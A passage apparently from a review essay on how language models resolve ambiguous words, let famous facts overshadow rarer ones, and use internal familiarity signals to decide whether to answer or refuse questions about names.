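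Some of the example sentences weaken the case, however. One pair for the patching test is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A model that reads from left to right has the same hidden state at "bank" in both, so copying it from one sentence to the other can't change anything. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue also comes after "bank", so the only context the hidden state there can reflect is the word "The". The researchers ran a control for word order, but only on Llama-3.2-3B and only for the distances between hidden states.

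### When the model reads a word too early

Even when the clue comes first, a model can lose track of it. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an example from 2025 in which a user says that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash advised against sandals at a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely.

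*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) attributes such errors to timing. It takes several layers for "fishing" to move the hidden state at "bank" towards the river meaning. The words of the question pass through the same layers and read from "bank" at each one, but an early layer at a later word can't read from a deeper layer at "bank". If the river meaning emerges only at layer 6, the first five layers of every later word can't use it. The words of the question may therefore pick up the wrong meaning before "bank" has the right one. The paper compares this to a race condition, a software fault where the result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first.

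Tests of this idea mainly used Gemma-2 9B. A typical prompt mentions a fishing rod and a bank, then asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. A second version asks whether it is a financial institution. The model had to answer both correctly, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. It did almost perfectly on the plain prompts, but mixing in three unrelated sentences from Wikipedia reduced accuracy to 50 percent in one arrangement. Unrelated sentences also reduced accuracy on prompts that named a new capital for a country or indicated the gender of someone in a particular job.

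Several measurements suggest that information passes from the ambiguous word to the question mainly in the middle layers. Attention to the word peaks there. From around layer 20, about halfway through the network, the eventual answer can be detected at the end of the question. Blocking access to the clue reduced accuracy only in the first half of the layers.

To see how the meaning of a word develops, they inserted its hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to describe the word. Two of the examples show the right meaning arriving only at layer 8:

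| Word and its meaning in the text | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bow", a ribbon | Bow and arrow | Bow and arrow | Decorative knot |
| "Spring", a source of water | A software framework | The season | A natural source of water |

Unrelated sentences in the prompt delayed the right meaning, as the timing account predicts.

The best evidence for the account comes from giving the model the right meaning sooner. Lepori and colleagues copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word from a later layer into an earlier one, which improved accuracy by more than 30 percent. The gain was similar when they held the copied state fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing doesn't explain it. Random changes to the hidden state helped much less. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked.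 No single combination came close to the full gain. The experiment therefore supports the account but doesn't provide a practical fix.

In some failures, the right meaning never appeared at the ambiguous word in any examined layer, so timing doesn't account for every failure. The main results held up in Llama-2 13B and a smaller Gemma model, but all three models tested are small and date from 2023 or 2024.

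Mozer and colleagues say that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error, but they still see it as a sign of a basic design limitation. A model can get around the limitation by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "river bank", those tokens are part of its input, so even the first layers can use them when processing later words. Mozer and colleagues call this a cop-out for such a simple inference, because people settle the meaning of "bank" without deliberate thought. They would prefer networks in which deep layers can pass information back to shallow ones.

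Current models are also very good at picking a word's meaning from a list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on choosing the right sense from WordNet, and the best was correct 95.6 percent of the time. The list makes this easier than ordinary reading, where nothing signals that a word has a second meaning. Some of the remaining errors may come from the test rather than the models, because expert reviewers also often disagreed about the hardest cases. Merging closely related senses improved both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. The results concern dictionary senses, so they don't show how well these models separate two people with the same name.

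### When the answer drifts

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe a different kind of failure, in which the right meaning is present at first but the wrong one replaces it in later layers. At the position where the model produces its answer, they found the vocabulary words that best matched the hidden state at each layer. For a prompt that mentioned a bank and a river, the matches in Qwen3-0.6B at layer 15 centred on words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, words such as "money" and "finance" had replaced them, and the model answered as if the bank were a financial one.

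The same thing can happen with people. One prompt described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who founded several companies. The model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". Most of that description also fits Musk, and his fame presumably raised the probability of his name further.

To measure the drift, Bhatia and colleagues divided the matching words into those that fit the context and those that fit the competing meaning. Their alignment score is the context-fitting words' share of the total cosine similarity. At the final layer, the score had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate.

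The score's correlation with errors is to be expected, because the model computes its answer from the same final hidden state at that position that the score is based on. The change across earlier layers is more informative, but the four models had between 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and larger models may retain the context much better.

Drift and bad timing could both occur in the same model, because Lepori and colleagues followed the hidden state at the ambiguous word, while Bhatia and colleagues followed the one at the answer. The state at the word could represent the right meaning while the state at the answer drifts towards the wrong one.

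### Drawing both meanings

A language model describing a bank soon has to settle on one meaning, but an image generator can draw two at once. Asked for a "beetle", one generator drew a Volkswagen Beetle in the form of an insect. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 image generators on 171 ambiguous words, with 50 images per word from each. Human judges found more than one meaning in about 5 percent of the images they could agree on. The rate was 60 percent for "heel" and 57 percent for "diamond", but only 0.5 percent for "bank". Some of the rates may be high because the meanings naturally appear together, as when a picture of a shoe also shows the heel of a foot.

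Kaskov and colleagues attribute the doubling to the part of the generator that turns text into numbers, which represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings. A single-word prompt provides no context to favour one of them. When a language model expanded each word into a fuller description, the rate of double meanings in one generator fell only slightly as scored by human judges, from 5.5 to 5.0 percent, but more as scored automatically, from 9.6 to 5.7 percent.

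Translating an image prompt can make it ambiguous. The Russian word "свидание" means a meeting between two people, but its English translation, "date", can also mean the fruit. In a test of 37 meanings of 17 such English words, the image generator drew the wrong meaning half the time. Expanding the prompt in Russian before translating it reduced the error rate to 22 percent.

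## How well-known facts displace those of a lesser-known neighbour

Overshadowing is an error in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one whose wording or subject overlaps with it. For example, a small model answered "Elon Musk" when given a description of Elon Ganor. The prompt contained clues pointing to Ganor, but they had too little effect on the answer. Overshadowing can happen even if every sentence in the training data is true.

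### A false answer from true sentences

Suppose a model trains on ten true sentences of the form "The cellist ___ comes from ___". Nine of them name different cellists from Ghent, and the tenth says that Lotte comes from Bruges. The loss for each sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right city:

| What the model has learned | Probability of "Ghent" for Lotte | Average loss | Lotte's share of the loss |
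|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is Ghent or Bruges | 0.5 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Nine in ten of these cellists come from Ghent | 0.9 | 0.33 | 71% |
| Which cellist comes from which city | 0 | 0 | none |

In the second row, the model has cut its loss by more than half without using the names. If training stops there, it will answer that Lotte comes from Ghent, which combines the name from one true sentence with the city from nine others.

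Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, define the error using two sets of statements that share a sequence of tokens X. The m statements in the larger set add distinguishing tokens a and have the answer Yₐ. The n statements in the smaller set add tokens b and have the answer Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives X with b and answers Yₐ. The relative error rate is

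R = p(Yₐ | X with b) / p(Yₐ | X with a)

R is 1 in the first two rows of the table, because the name makes no difference to the answer. It is 0 in the third row.

The relative popularity P is m/n, which is 9 for the cellists. The relative length L is the number of tokens in X and b together, divided by the number in b. If every word is one token, L is 5 here, because "The cellist Lotte comes from" has five words and only "Lotte" distinguishes her.

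### The 2024 experiments

The idea of knowledge overshadowing comes from an earlier paper by much the same team, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They define condition A as overshadowing condition B when p(y | A and B) ≈ p(y | A), so that B hardly affects the answer. When they asked OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. When they asked for black scientists, it named three people who are not black. The training data had 120,650 mentions of non-black scientists and 15,204 of black ones.

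For AI scientists, the count was 431 men and no women. Taken literally, the zero makes this a poor example of the theory, because a fact has to be in the training data before another can displace it. (The count probably missed some, as the model's list also included Fei-Fei Li.)

The better evidence comes from fine-tuning five open models on invented facts, with a controlled ratio between the common answer and the rare one. The relative error rate rose with the ratio in every model. These are the results for three of them on questions about where an event took place:

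| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-J-6B | 29% | 40% | 52% | 76% |
| Pythia-410M | 30% | 34% | 43% | 60% |

### A law for the error rate

In the 2025 paper, the team trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, so that neither meaning nor earlier knowledge could affect the results. They varied one quantity at a time. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and the model size S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, with P and L fixed at 5 when they weren't being varied. Each relation fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

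R = α log(P/P₀)

R = β log(L/L₀)

R = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the quantities marked with a zero are constants estimated from the data. According to the first equation, each doubling of P adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 5 to 10 raises it as much as going from 50 to 100. This can only hold over a limited range, because the error rate can't exceed 100 percent. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, two models had already reached that limit at a ratio of 100 to 1.

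The second equation means that a distinguishing word has less influence when more shared text surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o. When a short prompt put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model gave the cat no chance of being alive. When a longer prompt described the whole apparatus and still specified a dead cat, the model answered 50 percent, the answer to the famous version.

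The researchers used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The average relative error was 8 percent, so a typical prediction would be 46 or 54 percent when the true rate was 50. The 2024 results in the table fit less well. Llama-2-7B's error rate rose by 6 to 8 points per doubling throughout, but GPT-J's rose by about 9 points per doubling at first and by 24 points for the last doubling.

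The paper also offers a theoretical explanation based on an upper bound on the model's error on the common statements. This bound falls as m and L rise, but a low error on common statements doesn't imply a high error on rare ones. The derivation also treats everything except m and L as constant, so it doesn't explain the effect of size.

The evidence on size is the weakest of the three. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the average error rate for the Pythia models was 77 percent at 160 million parameters, 78 percent at 1.4 billion and 82 percent at 2.8 billion. Most of the apparent increase with size came from comparing these models with larger ones from other families, such as Llama-2-7B at 90 percent, which differ in more than size. In the fine-tuning experiments, the three largest models were also updated after every example, while the others were updated after every 16.

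### Longer training removes the error

In an independent test, Huang, Yan and colleagues (*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, 2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sentences and measured how often they made the error after every pass through the data. In various settings, the rate often rose to nearly 100 percent early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models both started making the error and recovered from it sooner.

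The proposed explanation is that training concentrates on whatever contributes most to the loss. In the example of the cellists, Lotte's sentence at first accounts for only 10 percent of the loss, so the model mostly learns about Ghent. Once it has, her sentence accounts for 71 percent, and the largest remaining improvement comes from learning that she is an exception. This is another case of a model learning broad patterns before fine distinctions.

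Huang and colleagues also found that, as the error rate fell, some attention heads began to put more than a fifth of their attention on the distinguishing token. When overshadowing got worse, some of these heads stopped doing so.

More training data slowed the recovery, because it contained more rare facts to learn. For a fixed amount of data, a higher P sped up the recovery, because each rare fact came with more common ones, which left fewer rare facts to learn. So the error rate depends on when training stops as well as on P, L and S. It isn't clear how this fits with the 2025 law, since Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models until they converged. Ordinary pretraining may repeat many rare facts too few times to get them past the overshadowed stage.

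### Whether larger models do worse

Later work mostly contradicts the claim that larger models have more trouble retaining rare facts. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

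Their theory, for a simple linear network, ranks each feature by its usefulness,

u = π λ

where π is how often its task occurs and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. A network with N dimensions keeps the N most useful features. Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and its features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their usefulness is then 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. A rare task with one feature of strength 1 has a usefulness of 0.05, which puts it fifth. A network with four dimensions never retains it, however long it trains, while one with five does. In their experiments, small networks briefly picked up a rare task after each encounter, then lost it again while training on common ones.

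*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models also recall academic references more accurately. The researchers asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked the details against publication databases. Among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of publications on the topic, which together explained 60 percent of the variance. But the details in a wrong reference need not come from a better-known paper, so this is evidence more about rare facts in general than about overshadowing.

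A test with multiple-choice questions comes closer to measuring displacement. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept the questions and right answers the same and varied how famous the wrong answers were, judging fame by Wikipedia page views. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Random wrong options | More famous than the right one | Less famous than the right one |
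|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the bias towards famous options is weaker in the stronger models. They base this on the correlation between being wrong and choosing a famous option, which partly depends on which options are offered. If every wrong option is more famous than the right one, every mistake counts as a preference for fame. The accuracy results don't fit their conclusion, because the two stronger models lost 6 to 7 points to famous wrong options and the two small ones lost nothing.

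The small models also did worse when one wrong option was very famous and two were moderately famous, with Llama-3-8B losing about 5 points and Qwen2.5-7B about 6. The stronger models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the results don't show how large the effect is now.

Reasoning before answering may help, but not reliably. The reasoning model o1-mini lost 5.6 points of accuracy, slightly less than the other two strong models. But in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a reasoning model received a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. It reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and solved the familiar puzzle, while a model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same.

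A model that makes these errors may lack the rarer fact, or may have it and not use it. Abdallah and colleagues first had five small models answer questions without any options. On the questions they got right, the models then chose the correct option only 52 percent of the time when all the wrong options were more famous. Some of this may reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format, since these models also did poorly with random options. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports a related failure in comparisons between entities, where models often rely on cues such as which entity is more popular or comes first, even when they can supply the relevant numbers themselves.

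### Amplifying the suppressed words

If the model has the rarer fact, a change in how it chooses its words might recover it. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called CoDA, uses contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions and favours the words whose probability differs most between them. It needs no further training:

1. Delete one token from the prompt X to make a shorter prompt X′, and calculate the model's next-token probabilities for both.
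2. For each prompt, keep only the plausible continuations, meaning those with at least 1 percent of the probability of the most likely one.
3. Compare the two lists. If they are very similar, the deleted token had little effect, which suggests that the rest of the prompt was suppressing it. The method also takes into account any continuations that are plausible only with the full prompt.
4. Repeat with other tokens until one counts as suppressed, then choose the continuation with the highest score:

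score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

Continuations that are plausible only with the full prompt get a similar correction. The effect of the subtraction is to remove whatever the model would have predicted anyway. Suppose the prompt is "The cellist Lotte comes from" and the method deletes "Lotte":

| City | Probability with "Lotte" | Probability without | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.12 |
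| Bruges | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Antwerp | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.10 |

The method corrects the error when only Ghent and Bruges are compared. But Antwerp has the highest score of all, because its tiny probability happened to triple, so the method replaces one wrong answer with another. The method also can't help if the name has no effect, because every score is then zero. Consistent with this, the measured benefit shrank as P and L increased.

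They tested CoDA on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. The headline gains of 27.9, 18.3 and 13.1 percentage points are the largest on each of three benchmarks. The table shows four of the results for Llama:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% |
| Proverbs with a requested new ending | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Answers from an altered document | 8.5% | 26.8% |

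These are substantial improvements, but the model still failed most of the time on three of the four tests. The last two tests also measure something slightly different from recalling a rare fact. In the document test, for example, the researchers replaced the true answer in a text with another name and counted that name as correct. The method therefore helps a model follow its prompt when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, which isn't always desirable.

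The detection step was less accurate. It predicted errors correctly in 18 to 53 percent of cases, compared with about 5 percent at best when the model was asked whether it was confident. On general tests the effects were small and mixed. For instance, accuracy rose from 22.1 to 24.3 percent on Natural Questions and fell from 42.7 to 41.2 percent on MMLU. The 2024 version of the method had similar limits. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it reduced Llama-2-7B's error rate on random tokens only from 96 to 83 percent.

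### Two people with one name

The definition covers namesakes if the shared tokens (X) include the name and the distinguishing tokens (b) are the clues around it. In a question about where the computer scientist Michael Jordan teaches, "Michael Jordan" belongs to X and "computer scientist" is b. If the question contains no clue, there is no b for the model to suppress or for contrastive decoding to amplify. A model that then answers about the basketball player has failed to report the ambiguity.

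The controlled experiments never used a shared name, but their design partly resembles the case of namesakes. In one training set, five different events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. Similarly, a famous namesake appears with many different clues (the Bulls, the NBA, the Olympics) that all lead to facts about the same man.

The design is less like a case where facts about a famous cellist displace those about an obscure one with a different name. The famous cellist's name would recur in many sentences, so the model could attach her city to that name instead of to cellists in general. The law is therefore better evidence that a majority answer displaces an exception than that facts about a famous person displace those about an obscure one.

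Direct evidence on namesakes comes from entity linkers, programs that match names in a text to entries in a database. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, had already used the term "entity overshadowing" for two entities that share a name when one is more common than the other. They tested eight linkers on 904 such pairs, using short passages from the web that mention one member of the pair. As a comparison, they collected 904 rare entities whose names are mostly unambiguous. Three of the linkers had these F1 scores:

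| Linker | Better-known namesake | Lesser-known namesake | Rare but mostly unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| GENRE | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| REL | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

GENRE and REL identified rare entities very well when the names were mostly unambiguous, so rarity alone was not the main problem. They did much worse when two entities shared a name, even on the better-known one, and worst on the lesser-known one.

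To find each linker's default answer, Provatorova and colleagues put the names in sentences with no useful clues. For lesser-known namesakes, REL wrongly gave its default answer 51 percent of the time, and these cases made up about two thirds of its errors. AIDA did so 20 percent of the time, and these cases made up about a third of its errors, so overshadowing doesn't explain most of AIDA's mistakes.

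Two people who did the same task scored about 0.95 on both the better-known and the lesser-known namesakes. But they chose between two candidates, while the linkers could pick any entity in the database, and the researchers had removed the passages that either person found ambiguous. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap in overall accuracy, but it is still informative that every linker did worse on the lesser-known namesakes and the people did not.

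## How a model decides whether it recognises a name

When a sentence gives no useful clues about a name, an entity linker returns its default answer. A chatbot can also decline to answer, depending partly on whether it recognises the name. Researchers have traced part of the mechanism behind this in a few models. The mechanism separates famous names from made-up ones very well, but nothing suggests that it is sensitive to how many people a name could refer to.

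### Refusal as the default

In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction because a sentence that begins this way almost always names a sport. But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

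The researchers traced the apology with an attribution graph, which maps the features that contribute to one output token and their effects on each other. Features related to sport made the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features made it more likely to apologise, and their effect was stronger. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant questions a premise or says that it lacks information.

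These features receive direct input from features that are generally active in dialogues between a user and an assistant. They therefore seem to be on by default, and something has to turn them off before the model will answer. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because a general feature for first names helps activate them.

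When a question is about Michael Jordan, the features that represent him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Recognising a name can suppress a refusal even when the model doesn't know the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, and then produced a plausible paper for someone in his field.

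The researchers tested this account by turning features up or down by hand:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known" features up | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" features up | No refusal |
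| Batson's papers | "Known answer" features up | The model makes up an answer |
| Karpathy's papers | "Known" features down | Eventually a refusal |

The account does not easily explain why the model did not refuse for Jordan. If the "unfamiliar name" features promote refusals, turning them up should have produced one, unless the "known" features outweighed them. The researchers also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Pushing that hard may put the network into states that ordinary text never produces, so the results are weaker evidence about how it normally works.

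### Known and unknown as directions

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) makes this account more plausible, because it had already reported similar features in other models, found with a more systematic search. The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they excluded the rest.

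They then applied sparse autoencoders to the hidden state at the last token of each name. For every latent, they calculated

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

To find a general latent, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. A latent for famous basketball players, which might score 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs and the other types, would therefore rank below one that scored 0.6 on all four. The researchers then reversed the subtraction and repeated the search to find a latent for unknown entities.

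The best latents were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 in the smaller model. The "unknown" latent responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". As expected, the "unknown" latents were active more often and the "known" ones less often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examines what a familiar name adds to the hidden state in another model, Phi-2. It compares matched prompts with real and invented names and finds the vocabulary words that best fit the difference between their hidden states. The words for real names were related to facts about those people, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, while the words for invented names like Halvard Kessler were only fragments of the names.

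Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether their directions affect refusals. They added a multiple of a latent's direction d to the hidden state h, starting at the last token of the name:

h′ = h + αd

On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Removing that direction from the outputs of all the model's layers made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, instead of refusing. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

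As in the Haiku experiments, the push was very large, about twice the length of the hidden state. Unlike in those experiments, pushing towards "unknown" made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The models and methods differ in so many ways that it is hard to explain the different result.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before the fine-tuning that taught it to refuse, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat version. This is good evidence that pretraining produces the familiarity signal and fine-tuning then connects it to refusals. Haiku's behaviour also fits this explanation, since it guessed a sport for Batkin outside a dialogue but declined to guess within one.

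The base model may already use this signal. Some attention heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads put less attention on unknown names, which would lose the model little, since it has no facts about them to recall. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the heads' attention even to known names.

The signal has much less influence on what a model reports about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown ones, and adding either direction shifted the answer without making it reliable. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked models which of two entities they recognised better. A model's rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how many of 36 models recognised each entity, but at about zero with its own record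 of recognising them. The second figure covers only entities that the model demonstrably recognised, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation. Still, models almost never ranked an invented name above one they recognised.

### Familiar names, unreliable facts

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models called Bielik to measure the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts about it. The names were for athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka asked the models to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to.

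Before the model produced any answer, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's neurons was. If neuron i has activity aᵢ, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

and the concentration is Σ pᵢ². Four equally active neurons have a concentration of 0.25, while a single neuron that does everything has a concentration of 1. A second measure applies the entropy formula used earlier for ambiguous names to the same shares.

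The table gives the better of the two measures for athletes. A value of 1 means that it separates famous names from invented ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. Because Brzezinka picked the best layer and measure for each model, even randomly shuffled labels could reach about 0.7. The other columns count the famous athletes, out of 42, about whom a model answered correctly five times out of five:

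| Model size | Famous versus invented names | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model distinguishes famous names from others almost perfectly, but its answers about them are mostly wrong. A typical wrong answer has the right person and sport but includes an invented honour, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict counts are somewhat too low because the grader also rejected answers cut short by the length limit. The lenient counts allow for this and rise just as steadily.

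Because the measures separated famous athletes just as well from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00) as from invented ones, odd spelling isn't the main reason the invented names stand out. The measures also partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82), so something about the invented names themselves plays a part. Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, which leaves larger models little room to improve, so the flat first column doesn't show that familiarity stops developing at 1.5 billion parameters.

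Among the famous athletes, neither the concentration measures nor a probe reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The best result, 0.93, came from a probe on the largest model, but it is based on only nine athletes with wrong answers and 33 with right ones.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests why this is so hard. It finds that errors based on a real association with the subject involve almost the same internal steps as correct recall. Errors without such an association depend much less on the subject's name. A false claim that Lewandowski won a championship would be an error of the first kind, so the model's internal steps would look much like those of correct recall.

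The Bielik models rarely acted on the signal. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or non-existent people, the models refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't fully explain their rarity. With the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not refuse all five times for any athlete. A familiarity signal therefore doesn't produce caution unless fine-tuning connects the two.

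### Invented concepts that sound real

Between famous names and obviously unfamiliar ones lie names that merely sound familiar. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model that gives information about one of these as if it existed is making it up. (A few may exist after all; a web search on a sample flagged about 5 percent.)

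Six open models made this mistake 16 percent of the time when asked whether the thing exists, and 33 percent of the time when asked what it means. On a sample of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash made it 6 and 42 percent of the time, respectively. The name is equally unfamiliar in both questions, so familiarity cannot explain the difference. A question that assumes something exists seems to make the model less cautious through some other mechanism.

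Jung and Gonen also tested whether invented concepts that resemble real ones draw more false answers. For each concept in a sample, they counted the false answers among 28 responses, from seven models and four kinds of question, and compared the counts with several properties of the concept:

| Property | Rank correlation with false answers |
|---|---|
| How probable the wording is to a language model | 0.19 |
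| How surprising its least expected word boundary is | −0.20 |
| How similar it is to the real concept it came from | 0.21 |

All three correlations have the sign one would expect if resemblance to something real partly triggered recognition, and the sign was the same in all seven models. But they are weak. Similarity has a correlation of 0.21, so it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the ranking. If both quantities are roughly bell-shaped, the invented concept closer to its original would draw more false answers than another invented concept about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The three properties also overlap, so their contributions can't simply be added.

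The choice of model affects the rate of false answers far more than resemblance does. Averaged over all questions, Gemma 3 12B gave false answers 73 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7 percent. But Llama also declined relatively often when asked about common concepts that do exist. Jung and Gonen didn't examine the models' internals, so their correlations are only indirect evidence about the familiarity signal.

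Some answers confused the invented concept with a real one. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model might describe the real death-inducing signaling complex without mentioning the switch. Jung and Gonen inspected 50 invented concepts that a model had replaced with a similarly spelled one found in the documents. In 25 cases the replacement was another way of writing the same concept, in 20 it was a different concept, and the other five were unclear. The sample included only small changes in spelling, so it doesn't show how common such switches are overall.

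### Sharing a name with someone famous

An obscure person with a distinctive name gets some protection from this mechanism. Gemma-4-12B refused questions about obscure athletes at least as often as questions about invented ones. Jung and Gonen likewise found that how often models declined to answer questions about invented concepts correlated much more strongly with how often they declined for rare concepts (0.78) than for common ones (0.31).

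A famous namesake could turn off the caution that an obscure person's name would otherwise trigger. Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents by whether the model could recall facts about the entity, and their method did not account for how many people have the name. The same latent could therefore activate equally strongly for a name with one famous bearer and a name with five. Both their study and Anthropic's use Michael Jordan as the standard example of a known entity, though a Berkeley computer scientist has the same name. The effect of a famous namesake is an inference from how the signal works, and no one seems to have tested it directly.

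The two Marta Oldenkamps show what the inference depends on. Let k be the strength of the "known" features, from 0 to 1. Suppose the caution starts at 1, unfamiliarity adds 1 − k, and the "known" features subtract 2k:

caution = 1 + (1 − k) − 2k = 2 − 3k

The model declines if the result is positive. All the numbers are invented:

| Question about | k | Caution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glaciologist | 0.9 | −0.7 | Answers Utrecht |
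| An equally obscure cellist with a unique name | 0.1 | 1.7 | Declines |
| The cellist, if k depends on the name alone | 0.9 | −0.7 | Answers, probably Utrecht (wrong) |
| The cellist, if k depends on the person the context picks out | 0.1 | 1.7 | Declines |

Context can lower k for the cellist only if it separates the two women before the model computes the signal. The evidence on timing leaves both orders possible. Familiarity was clearest from about layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B, while Sakata and colleagues found that namesakes had separated by layer 8 in Llama-2 7B. The two models have different numbers of layers, so the comparison is only rough, but context could well separate the women early enough.

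This requires the clue to come before the name. In "Where was Marta Oldenkamp, the cellist, born?", the clue comes too late to change the familiarity signal at the name. Later tokens could still correct it. The "can't answer" features in Haiku were active where the answer begins, after the model had read the whole question.

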